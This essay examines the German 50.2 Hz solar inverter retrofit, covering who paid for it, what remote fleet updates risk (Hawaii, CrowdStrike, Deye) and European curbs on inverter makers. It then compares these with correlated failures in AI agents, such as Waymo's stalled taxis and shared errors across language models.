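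The economic committee of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states and had to approve the ordinance, objected on 1 June 2012. Small operators had to choose their form of regulation by 30 June, and the committee thought it unacceptable to make the simplified form less attractive while they were deciding. It also feared that some would switch to the standard form, despite its paperwork, just to recover this cost.

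The committee proposed treating the retrofit as a cost outside an operator's control, like the charges it pays to use the high-voltage grid. Every operator could then raise its revenue cap each January by the amount it expected to spend that year and settle any difference from actual costs later. Regulators could set flat rates for the work to stop operators from passing on inflated bills. The environment committee was content with the draft as it stood. On 15 June the Bundesrat changed the cost rule so that small operators could recover their costs promptly, as BDEW had demanded.

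The change probably helped the timetable as well as the operators' finances. A municipal utility that had to pay half the cost would have had a reason to delay the work, and the programme depended on such utilities to write to owners and send out electricians.

### What owners and manufacturers paid

An owner could ask for a particular electrician, and the distribution operator had to give the request reasonable consideration. The owner then paid any extra cost, under section 8 of the ordinance (Bundesministerium der Justiz). For example, if the operator's contractor would have charged 300 euros and the owner's electrician charged 380, the owner paid 80. Owners also lost some time, and a little output if the inverter was off during the visit.

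The solar part of the ordinance contains no fines, but an owner who refused to cooperate could lose the feed-in tariff. The bill of March 2012 allows a rough estimate of how much that was worth. It proposed 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for new rooftop plants larger than 10 kW, and assumed that solar plants run for the equivalent of 900 hours a year at full output. On those figures, a 29 kW plant earns

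$$29\ \text{kW} \times 900\ \text{h} \times 0.165\ \text{euros/kWh} \approx 4{,}300\ \text{euros a year}$$

Older plants received higher tariffs, so their owners stood to lose more income if they refused the free visit. Few of them are likely to have thought refusing was worth that risk.

The ordinance assigned no share of the cost to inverter manufacturers. They had to supply data about old models and, for some models, new software. Döring lists their administrative costs separately from the 175 million euros. The rules on cost recovery mention only network operators, so manufacturers presumably absorbed these costs or charged for their help. A warranty claim against them would probably have failed, because the inverters had met the standard in force when they were sold.

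Nor did the people who had written the standard pay anything, although they had made the only avoidable mistake in the whole affair.

### Saxony's objection

Saxony wanted to replace the cost rule with a single sentence entitling distribution operators to bill plant owners for the retrofit. In its motion of 12 June 2012, three days before the Bundesrat's vote, it conceded that customers' bills would rise only marginally and for only three years, but argued that this did not justify charging them. It wanted customers to pay only if the cost to an individual owner was out of proportion to the income that the law guaranteed from the plant.

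On that test, Saxony was right. A 29 kW plant would earn 4,300 euros a year at the tariff proposed for new plants. The average cost of 200 to 560 euros is 5 to 13 per cent of that, or between two and a half and seven weeks' income. Saxony pointed out that most of the affected plants were older and would receive comparatively high tariffs for years to come, so the true share was smaller. It added that the 10 kW limit exempted most private rooftop plants. A 560 euro bill would have been harder on the owner of an 11 kW plant, at about a third of a year's income on the same assumptions, but the owner could still have paid it over the life of the plant.

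Saxony also argued that owners had caused the cost. The Renewable Energy Sources Act already required them to pay for connecting their plants to the grid. Saxony regarded the retrofit as only a technical improvement to that connection, so it saw no reason to divide the cost differently.

The comparison with a new connection is weaker than it looks, because someone who builds a solar plant can first decide whether the plant is worth the cost of the cable and the meter. The retrofit cost arose later, because the connection rules had been wrong. An owner who had asked for a trip threshold of 51 Hz in 2009 would have been asking the installer to break those rules. Owners also hadn't saved money by using the dangerous setting, since setting a different threshold in the same inverter at the factory would have cost almost nothing.

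Saxony could have made a better case without blaming the owners. Many legal systems hold people responsible for the risks of a profitable activity even when they have done nothing wrong. Solar owners profited from the growth that made the old setting dangerous, so they could fairly have paid to make it safe. But this reasoning applies equally to the small rooftop plants that Saxony would have exempted. Under its proposal, the owner of a 15 kW plant would have paid for a correction while a neighbour with 9 kW paid nothing and kept the old setting.

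### Would sending owners a bill have slowed the work?

According to Saxony's motion, the government justified its draft rule by saying it feared the work would not be finished in time if owners had to pay.

Saxony answered that paying for the work and organising it were separate matters, as they were in the law that authorised the ordinance. Distribution operators could still choose the electricians, arrange the visits and advance the money, while owners only had to cooperate and pay the bill. Saxony expected operators to negotiate bulk discounts, if only to reduce the amount they had to advance, so owners would get a good price.

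If the operator has already paid the electrician, an owner who disputes the bill cannot delay the retrofit by leaving the inverter at 50.2 Hz. The grid is already safer, and the dispute is only about a debt of a few hundred euros. But operators would have had many debts to collect. If only 2 per cent of 400,000 owners had refused to pay, operators would have faced 8,000 disputes, many of them with owners who had followed the rules.

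Separating the two helps less with the stage before the visit. Operators relied on owners' answers to the questionnaire, and an owner expecting a bill has a reason to answer late or look for an exemption. The threat to the feed-in tariff would have made most owners comply, but operators would have had more claims to check.

The outcome does not clearly support either side. The programme ran late even though owners paid nothing. The agency that reported the delay blamed the number of parties involved, and Saxony's plan would have given them one more thing to settle. The later programme for other plants went more smoothly even though owners paid part of the cost, but it covered far fewer plants, and they were larger.

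The final ordinance still split the cost between network charges and the levy, despite Saxony's objections. Given how little was at stake for each household, the government's caution was reasonable. Saxony had shown that owners could afford to pay and that charging them need not have stopped the work, but not that collecting a few hundred euros from each of several hundred thousand people would be worth the trouble.

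### Should those who benefit pay?

Charging customers is easier to justify by their benefit from the retrofit than by anything they did. ENTSO-E had estimated that a partial blackout would cause 880 million euros of damage per hour, so a retrofit costing 175 million euros would pay for itself by preventing about twelve minutes of blackout. Everyone connected to the grid benefited, including solar plant owners, who were also customers and paid the same small surcharge.

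Payments still only roughly matched benefits. Customers in sunny rural districts paid more than people in cities, and heavy industry paid less than its electricity use would suggest. The largest group of beneficiaries, people outside Germany, paid nothing. A collapse would have spread across the continental grid, so households in France and Poland benefited from work that German customers paid for. Germany benefited in the same way from the Italian retrofit.

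Another approach is to charge whoever could have prevented the problem most cheaply, whom lawyers and economists call the cheapest cost avoider. The aim is more to give that party a reason to be careful next time than to do justice to the past. In 2005 that party was clearly the people writing the connection rules. They could have specified several thresholds instead of one, which would have taken some discussion and a few lines of text. By 2012 changing the rules could no longer undo the damage, and the distribution operators could organise the repair most cheaply because they could place orders for thousands of plants at a time.

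The German rule put the right party in charge of the repair but gave nobody a financial reason to prevent the next problem. Distribution operators had helped shape the old connection rules, yet they recovered their costs in full. Paying part of the cost from their profits might have encouraged them to consider the wider grid when they next helped write a standard. But it would also have hurt the companies whose cooperation the retrofit needed, including small utilities that had played no part in writing the old rules. Charging the standards association instead might have made engineers hesitate to sit on a committee that could be billed 175 million euros ten years later.

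### Why owners paid part of the cost from 2015

The government chose a different rule for the 2015 programme. Owners had to arrange the work themselves and pay for it first. Section 21 of the ordinance entitles them to a refund of 75 per cent of whatever the work costs above 7.50 euros per kilowatt of installed capacity. For a plant of P kilowatts and a cost of C euros, the owner's share is

$$
\text{share} =
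\begin{cases}
C, & C \le 7.5P \\
7.5P + 0.25\,(C - 7.5P), & C > 7.5P
\end{cases}
$$

Consider a 1,000 kW plant whose retrofit costs 20,000 euros. The owner pays the first 7,500 euros alone. Of the remaining 12,500 euros, the owner pays a quarter, or 3,125 euros. The owner's total is therefore 10,625 euros, and the transmission operator refunds 9,375. At other costs, the same plant's bill divides like this:

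| Cost of the retrofit | Owner pays | Refund | Owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 0 euros | 100% |
| 20,000 euros | 10,625 euros | 9,375 euros | 53% |
| 60,000 euros | 20,625 euros | 39,375 euros | 34% |

The rule leaves ordinary costs with the owner and shares unusually high ones with customers. The owner still pays a quarter of every additional euro, and so has a reason to look for a cheaper contractor. Solar owners had no such reason, because someone else paid for their retrofits.

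An owner who wanted a refund had to submit a cost estimate before ordering the work. The transmission operator then had four weeks to object if the price was well above the price for comparable plants in its area, or if it could not follow the calculation. After an objection, the owner could revise the estimate or ask the Federal Network Agency to decide within six weeks. This procedure is manageable for about 19,600 plants, but for half a million solar plants it could have cost more than the electricians' work.

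Transmission operators recovered the refunds entirely through network charges, not the levy. They could also recover the cost of spot checks this way. The ordinance required them to spot-check plants in the 2015 programme, but its solar part has no such requirement.

Owners in the 2015 programme could also be fined for leaving the old settings in place, having the work done late or badly, failing to send proof, or refusing access for a spot check. Confirming receipt of the operator's letter too late was also an offence, though that alone did not trigger the separate sanction under the Renewable Energy Sources Act.

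Applying this formula to the solar plants shows how differently the government treated the two groups. A 29 kW plant would have had a threshold of 217.50 euros. If its retrofit had cost about 200 euros, the low estimate, the owner would have paid the whole bill. At the high estimate of 560 euros, the owner would have paid about 300 euros. For the 9 GW in the study, owners would have paid between 65 and 94 million euros in total, and customers at most 81 million.

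Wind and biomass owners could reasonably have asked why they were treated worse than solar owners. They too had followed the rules in force when they built their plants, and many also received guaranteed tariffs. If retrofitting all 47.6 GW had cost at least 7.50 euros per kilowatt, they would have paid 357 million euros before customers contributed anything, twice the high estimate for the original solar programme. The difference is hard to justify by who caused the problem, but it makes more sense on administrative grounds. A company with a 2.4 megawatt plant, the average in the 2015 programme, can hire its own contractor and claim a refund, so there was less reason to exempt it from paying.

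### Paying owners to make the change

Italy offered owners financial incentives to retrofit older plants. In Britain, whose grid is separate from the continental one, network companies paid owners of small generators to change protection settings that could disconnect the generators unnecessarily. They did this through the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme, which started in 2019.

Offering owners a payment is practical because the owner, who knows the plant and usually has an electrician, makes the arrangements, and the network company deals only with people who come forward. But a flat payment suits some plants better than others. If the offer is 400 euros, an owner whose electrician charges 250 gains 150 euros, while one who would have to pay 550 has no financial reason to accept. The owners who have the lowest costs or are keenest accept first, and the network company has to raise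 its offer or impose a duty to reach the rest.

Whether an offer is enough therefore depends on how many plants the grid can safely leave uncorrected. Owners of at least 71 per cent of the affected capacity would have had to accept to bring the German solar output at risk down from 10.9 GW to the country's limit of 3.16 GW. The required share is higher if the inverters that nobody could adjust are excluded. Germany would still have needed its central list of thresholds, because owners choosing their own settings might all have picked the same one.

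## What changes when a whole fleet can be corrected remotely?

A maker that can reach its inverters over a network can correct them in a day instead of several years, as the American company Enphase did in Hawaii in 2015. The same connection lets a single mistake or hostile command reach every inverter before anyone can react. Releasing a change in stages limits the damage from most mistakes, but it would not reveal a fault like the German one, which has no effect until the grid frequency reaches 50.2 Hz.

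### What Germany would have saved

According to the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem*, electricians had to visit most plants because remote maintenance was often possible only at plants well above 100 kW. The average plant in the programme had a capacity of 29 kW.

With a remote connection to every inverter, Germany could have avoided most of the 65 to 175 million euros that the visits were expected to cost, and could have finished much sooner after the ordinance came into force in July 2012. But a connection would not have shortened the roughly two years that engineers and ministries had already spent agreeing on what to change and who would pay. It also would not have helped with inverters whose software could not accept a new threshold.

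Remote access would have made the inverters easier to identify. German distribution operators had to rely on questionnaires filled in by owners, whereas a manufacturer that exchanges data with its inverters can read their models and current settings directly.

### Hawaii's update in a day

Enphase makes microinverters, small inverters that each serve a single solar panel. In 2015, Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric announced that they had remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 of them. These belonged to about 25,000 solar installations, according to a later Enphase announcement. The change took one day, according to IEEE Spectrum, whose figures come from an Enphase manager. Enphase's servers already exchanged data with each device every five minutes over the building's power lines, so the company only had to send new parameters.

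The old settings made the inverters disconnect at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. The new ones let them tolerate larger deviations and wait longer before disconnecting, as Enphase's chief executive explained in Greentech Media's *Can Microinverters Stabilize Hawaii’s Shaky Grid?*. GE Energy Consulting's *Oahu Distributed PV Grid Stability Study* (2016) gives the frequency limits that the utility used in its model of Oahu, the most populous island. American grids run at 60 Hz:

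| Solar plants | Lower trip threshold | Upper trip threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Old settings | 59.3 Hz | 60.5 Hz |
| New settings | 57.0 Hz | 63.0 Hz |

The main risk on Oahu was a shortage of power, so its problem was more like Germany's 49.5 Hz problem than the 50.2 Hz one. One coal plant could supply up to 30 per cent of the island's demand. If it failed, the frequency would fall, and solar plants with the old settings would disconnect before the first step of load shedding. Enphase's inverters had a combined capacity of about 140 megawatts, not much less than the 180 megawatts of the largest fossil-fuelled plant.

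With the new settings, all the updated plants in the model still disconnect at the same frequency, but that frequency is much further from normal operation, as in Spain.

Enphase and Hawaiian Electric did not say what the update cost, but they said it saved "tens of millions of dollars" in site visits. That seems high. Even 20 million dollars would be 800 dollars for each of the 25,000 systems, while the German experts expected costs of 200 to 560 euros per plant. Both companies had a reason to report a large number, though labour may also have cost more in Hawaii.

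The share of inverters that the update did not reach is also uncertain. The announcement mentions no failures. It says that more than 60 per cent of some 51,000 solar customers had Enphase equipment, or at least 30,600 systems. If the update covered 25,000, nearly a fifth of those Enphase systems either missed it or did not need it. But Greentech Media counted only slightly more than 800,000 Enphase microinverters in all of Hawaii, which suggests that the update reached almost all of them.

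GE Energy Consulting's firmer figure, which covers solar plants of all makes on Oahu, is that about 70 of 343 megawatts, or 20 per cent, still had the old limits in March 2016. Some makers had no comparable connection to their inverters. Fronius had installers in Hawaii request an access code from its technical support and change the country setting on the inverter itself, much as in Germany.

Sending the parameters was also the quickest part of the work. *Smart Inverter Utility Experience in Hawaii* (Hoke, 2019) describes the update as a major effort that would have been even harder without one dominant manufacturer. Germany had no dominant manufacturer, so it would have needed many updates through many companies' systems.

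Wider limits also leave repair crews less protected from electrical islands. Hoke reports tests on three inverters in which the new settings kept an island running about 75 milliseconds longer, though no island lasted more than 0.7 seconds. Hawaii now requires new inverters to accept remote upgrades, but Hoke says someone still has to verify the settings in the field.

### How one update crashed eight million computers

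CrowdStrike sells security software and frequently sends it configuration files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty one. The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, an average of about 100,000 a minute.

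The defect was already on the computers. CrowdStrike had added a check for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to The Hacker News (2024), the check's definition had 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that earlier files had accepted any value for the last input, so the software never needed to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the software tried to read the missing input from memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

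CrowdStrike had tested the check in March and relied on those tests in July. It also ran every new file through a validation program, but TechTarget reports that a flaw in that program let the faulty file pass.

Withdrawing the file did not help computers that had already received it. They crashed whenever they started, usually before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file, and computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected ones recovered.

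An inverter that loses its network connection after a bad update would also need a visit. Electricians in the German programme retrofitted about 8,000 plants a month, and at that rate visiting 400,000 disabled plants would take more than four years. Enphase reduced this risk by sending parameters rather than new software, but the CrowdStrike file that crashed computers was also configuration data.

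The German visits were slow, but they limited how far a mistake could spread. An electrician who typed in the wrong threshold affected only one plant. An error in the national list could have affected every inverter of a model, but the visits were spread over years, which left time to find it.

### The disabled Deye inverters

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message. They contained hardware and software from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer. Sol-Ark, an American company, sells inverters like these under its own name.

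The accounts conflict. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown a message, and that it had not controlled them remotely. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes shutdowns in three countries and says inverters without an internet connection kept working. It also says the affected devices had not come from Sol-Ark, whereas heise online describes them as Sol-Ark inverters. Sol-Ark denied any control over Deye's actions.

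The cause may have been commercial. EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), competitors of Sol-Ark, wrote that the on-screen messages mentioned exclusivity agreements. Deye may have sent a command, or the software may have contained a rule that blocked inverters sold outside an agreed region. If BornCity is right about the offline devices, the internet connection played some part either way.

These companies and outlets give no reliable count of affected inverters, and nobody reported any effect on a power grid, so the incident is weak evidence about what would happen to a national fleet. But it suggests that a manufacturer's software can disable inverters that customers have bought and installed.

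### Who can reach Europe's inverters?

Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council said in an article carried by Euronext, "Every inverter manufacturer has access to their inverters via the internet." His association represents European competitors of the Chinese manufacturers, so it gains from restrictions on them. But manufacturers need this access to update the inverters' software, and DW notes that remote shut-off normally serves safety or grid stability.

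The solar capacity that can be reached remotely is far larger than the German fleet of 2012. *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, a European Parliament question to the European Commission, gives figures for Chinese vendors. In *60 Hurts per Second*, the security company Bitdefender describes flaws it found in the online platforms of Deye and Solarman that could have given outsiders control of solar plants.

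| Source | What it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Huawei inverters in Europe | over 115 GW |
| European Parliament | Inverters from six Chinese vendors in Europe, including Huawei | over 219 GW |
| Bitdefender | Solar plants worldwide on the affected platforms | 195 GW |
| Döring and colleagues | First German retrofit programme | 14.5 GW |

The parliamentary question compares these capacities with a loss of 2.2 GW before the Spanish blackout of 2025 and concludes that the vendors could shut down Europe's grid. That comparison is poor because excessive voltage drove the blackout. The reference incident of 3 GW is a better one. At 75 per cent output, switching off 4 GW of solar capacity, about 3.5 per cent of Huawei's total, would cause a loss that large. The conclusion therefore still holds if enough of the inverters are online and accept the maker's commands, which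 the capacity figures alone do not establish.

The German retrofit offers little protection against remote shutdown commands, because a command to switch off works at any frequency. Anyone who can change settings remotely could also set all the thresholds back to the same value. Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany's information security office warned of Chinese interference after the energy law reform of January 2025.

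The European Commission regards the danger as serious. An EU official quoted in Finance.ua's *ЄС забороняє китайські сонячні інвертори через кіберзагрози* said hostile states could, in the worst case, cause blackouts. The official based this on both secret and public information from member states, so outsiders can check only part of it. China's commerce ministry rejects the resulting restrictions, and the manufacturer Sungrow says it complies with EU rules.

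The Commission has started by restricting funding, with guidance in April 2026 that bars EU-funded projects from using inverters from high-risk suppliers. Projects already in preparation were exempt if their sponsors notified the Commission by 1 May and submitted them for decision before 1 November (pv magazine, *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*, 2026). In September the Commission refused to postpone the November deadline (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026). An expert group has since recommended restrictions in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers*, 2026).

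The funding rule does not change inverters that are already installed, and Euronews (2026) lists existing equipment as an open question. The Commission expects using other suppliers to raise the cost of new projects by less than 2 per cent. Lithuania has gone further and banned remote Chinese access to the management systems of solar, wind and storage plants.

Blocking a manufacturer's remote access to its inverters also blocks its software fixes. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made connected inverters. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters To The Covered List* explains that previously approved models may still receive software updates, including security fixes, until at least January 2029. American officials consider foreign inverters a security risk, but they are keeping the remote connection open because the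 installed inverters need updates.

### Releasing a change in stages

Software companies, including providers of AI models, often use a staged rollout to keep a bad change from reaching every user. Suppose a manufacturer wants to update one million inverters. It plans to update 1 per cent of them, wait a day, extend the update to 10 per cent, wait another day, and then update the rest. If the update contains a fault that shows within a day, it will appear when only 10,000 inverters have been updated.

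| When the manufacturer notices the fault | Inverters affected, staged rollout | Inverters affected, single release |
|---|---|---|
| During the first stage | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| During the second stage | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| After the last stage | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In this example the manufacturer stops after the first stage, and 990,000 inverters never get the fault. If every affected inverter needed a visit, electricians working at the German rate would take about five weeks to repair 10,000 and more than ten years to repair a million.

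The first stage has to include inverters of every model and software version in the fleet, preferably chosen at random. The manufacturer also has to treat a missing report as a possible fault, since an inverter that has lost its connection cannot report one. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost at once, so even a short wait after updating the first 1 per cent would have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike included staged deployment among its remedies.

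A power grid limits the size of each stage as well. If the inverters served a million plants of 29 kW, the first 100,000 would have a capacity of 2.9 GW, and the grid could survive losing all of them. The last step in the example would add 26 GW at once. Ten steps of 100,000 plants would keep the possible loss at each step below the reference incident, but the rollout would take about a week longer. When an update repairs a dangerous setting, more plants would also keep that setting during the extra days.

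Staging offers little protection against sabotage. An attacker who controls the manufacturer's servers can skip the stages and send a command to every inverter at once, unless the inverters themselves, or a second company, enforce the delay.

Faults that appear seldom are harder to catch, though larger stages help if they strike inverters independently. If each of n inverters has a probability p of failing on a given day, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

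$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A fault that affects one inverter in 10,000 each day has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the first stage and a chance of more than 99.9 per cent in the second.

The 50.2 Hz fault depended on an event that every inverter experiences at the same moment, so adding inverters to a stage does not improve the odds. Only the waiting time T and the average rate of the event, λ, matter:

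$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

Suppose the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz in daylight once every ten years on average. The two-day wait would then have about a 0.05 per cent chance of including such an event. The manufacturer would have to wait thirty years for a 95 per cent chance.

Even if the frequency had reached 50.2 Hz during the first stage, people might have learned nothing from it. The 10,000 plants would have disconnected as instructed, but losing less than 0.3 GW would hardly have affected the grid. The German fleet in fact grew over about six years, far more slowly than any software company's rollout, and no stage revealed the problem with the shared threshold.

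Engineers can find such a fault sooner by creating the rare event in a laboratory. Hoke describes tests in which real inverters were connected to a live simulation of Hawaii's grid, and manufacturers corrected the abnormal behaviour with new software. Such a simulation could have revealed the German fault only if it had included the rest of the fleet.

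## Do AI agents share defects in the way the inverters did?

Some AI agents share defects in the way the inverters did. In December 2025, driverless taxis in San Francisco blocked streets when many of them at once followed a cautious rule that had worked for a small fleet. German engineers had feared a similar problem with solar inverters, each of which behaved correctly on its own. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current AI agents, also make the same outright mistakes as one another, and agents that exchange messages can lead one another to act harmfully.

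### Three kinds of joint failure

*Crowding* occurs when an action is right for one agent but harmful when many take it together. The inverters threatened the grid in this way because they shared a 50.2 Hz shutoff threshold.

A *repeated error* is a mistake that every copy of an agent makes, such as a wrong answer to a medical question. It harms the first person who relies on it, and a larger fleet repeats the harm more often.

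*Contagion* occurs when agents influence one another by communicating, so that one agent's act changes what the others do.

Crowding and repeated errors are common-cause failures, in which several units fail together because of one cause, here usually a shared defect. Contagion can start with a single agent, but it needs a channel through which the agents can reach each other. An investigator could tell the three apart by running the same agents under different conditions:

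| | One agent alone | Many agents kept apart | Many agents in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | no harm | harm once enough of them act together | much the same as when kept apart |
| Repeated error | harm | harm in proportion to their number | much the same as when kept apart |
| Contagion | little or no harm | little or no harm | harm that spreads after contact |

After a real incident, investigators usually have only logs. If agents changed course just after reading a message, contagion is likely. If agents with no contact did the same thing, they probably share a defect. Investigators then have to ask whether one agent acting alone would have done any damage. An incident can also combine several kinds of failure.

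### Waymo's stalled taxis

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Traffic signals went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road, some in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the rule behind the stops. The cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes also asks a remote employee to confirm the safest choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

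In a filing with the state's utilities regulator, CPUC, Waymo reported no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal, the remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark signals. Mass Transit (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. About nine minutes later, Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

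*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, January 2026) reported that Waymo was not disclosing how many cars were involved. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing in March 2026, reported almost 1,600 stoppages. The number of cars was probably lower, because one car can stop several times. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or roughly four successful crossings for every stoppage, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere, for instance behind another stalled taxi.

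An invented fleet shows why such a rule can work in a small outage and fail in a large one. Suppose each moving car sends a request every ten minutes on average, and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. With 100 cars, they receive 10 a minute and keep up easily. With 500 cars, they receive 50 a minute at first, and a queue forms. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer. If N is the number of cars, C the staff's capacity per minute and λ the number of requests per moving car per minute, the number of waiting cars settles at

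$$W = N - \frac{C}{\lambda} = 500 - \frac{20}{0.1} = 300$$

Only 200 cars are then moving. The staff clear 20 of the 300 waiting cars each minute, so each car waits about 15 minutes. Once such a fleet has 200 cars, each car Waymo adds increases the number of stationary cars by one.

This is an example of crowding because, as in Germany, people wrote a cautious rule for a small fleet, and the fleet then outgrew it. Neither Waymo nor the officials draw this comparison. The parallel is imperfect, because the inverters would have switched off within a fraction of a second, while the taxis' backlog built up over most of an hour. A single stopped car could also cause harm. One taxi was enough to block a fire truck, and before August 2023 San Francisco officials had already documented dozens of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and obstructing traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California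 Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety specialist quoted in Mexico Business News, blamed Waymo's management of its operations. He said driverless cars often stop and request help when their software is uncertain, and too many had done so at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some taxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order. This is hard if the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites another researcher, Missy Cummings, who wants regulators to set rules for remote assistance.

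At the March hearing, a city supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the taxis (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). By then Waymo had announced its main correction, an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for firefighters and police. In May 2026 it gave the state regulator more information on protecting passengers during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). The update addresses the cause Waymo identified, but it replaces one fleet-wide rule with another, so a mistake in the new rule would also affect every car.

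### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Repeated errors are easier to measure than crowding, because researchers can put the same questions to many models and compare the wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, since two good models will agree on most right answers anyway. They then counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

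| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5 per cent of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than random guessing would predict.

A shared developer or base model increased the agreement, but by less than one might expect. With the other measured features held constant, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture, identifiable only on the Hugging Face leaderboard, added 7.6 points. Some closely related models made almost identical errors. One of Meta's Llama models and a version of it with image processing added, for example, gave the same wrong answer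 to 97 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect on shared errors than having the same developer did. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions they both missed. A customer who buys from two providers may therefore get less variety than they expect.

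Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison, however. Question writers choose wrong answers that look plausible, so two people who had never met would often fall for the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and had each model answer every question five times. Among the pairings of answers in which at least one model was wrong, they counted the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated how large this share would be if the two models erred independently, taking into account how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other 36 models. The corrected score is

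$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{observed}} - A_{\text{expected}}}{1 - A_{\text{expected}}}$$

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. If two models gave the same wrong answer in 30 per cent of these pairings and 20 per cent was expected, κ would be 0.125. When the researchers grouped the pairs by how different their writing was, the group averages ranged from roughly 0.09 to 0.17. So after the correction the models still shared errors more often than expected, but the effect was much smaller than the raw rates suggest.

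Someone responsible for a fleet should look at both measures. The correction discounts wrong answers that most models tend to give, which helps show whether two particular models are unusually alike. But if every agent in a hospital gives the same wrong dose, patients face the same danger whether or not most models tend to make that mistake.

Forecasts allow a test without multiple-choice answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models, for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, although three different companies had developed them. If three forecasts have equally large errors, with variance σ² and correlation r, the variance of their average is

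$$\sigma^2_{\text{avg}} = \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1 + 2r}{3}$$

With the models' errors correlated at r = 0.77, averaging the three models removes only about 15 per cent of the error variance, compared with 67 per cent if the errors were independent.

Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), which accounts for part of this correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss each outcome by the same amount. The figure therefore exaggerates how much the models share a defect. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", which is better evidence of a common bias.

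*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives an example closer to the work of an AI agent. Programs that write code sometimes call for software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. In one test, a larger Llama model took over whenever a smaller one had failed to find a valid package, and it succeeded in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same names, such as "fastyaml" and "vectorcache", so an attacker could reach users of both with one false package. The test does not show how much the larger model failed because it came from the same family. No model from another family was tried on the same cases, and some of them may have been too hard for any model.

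All these measurements compare different models. Agents in a fleet that runs on a single model differ only in their instructions, their tools and the material they are working on, so their repeated errors are likely to be more alike than those of different models are on average.

### Can sameness do harm without a failure?

Economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can lower the average quality of decisions even without a sudden shock. If several employers rank applicants with the same program and it underrates an excellent candidate, they all overlook her. If they had used separate methods, one of them might have noticed her, even if each method was less accurate than the shared program. Monoculture does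 not always lower the quality of decisions, but Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the conditions for this effect hold in a wide range of standard models.

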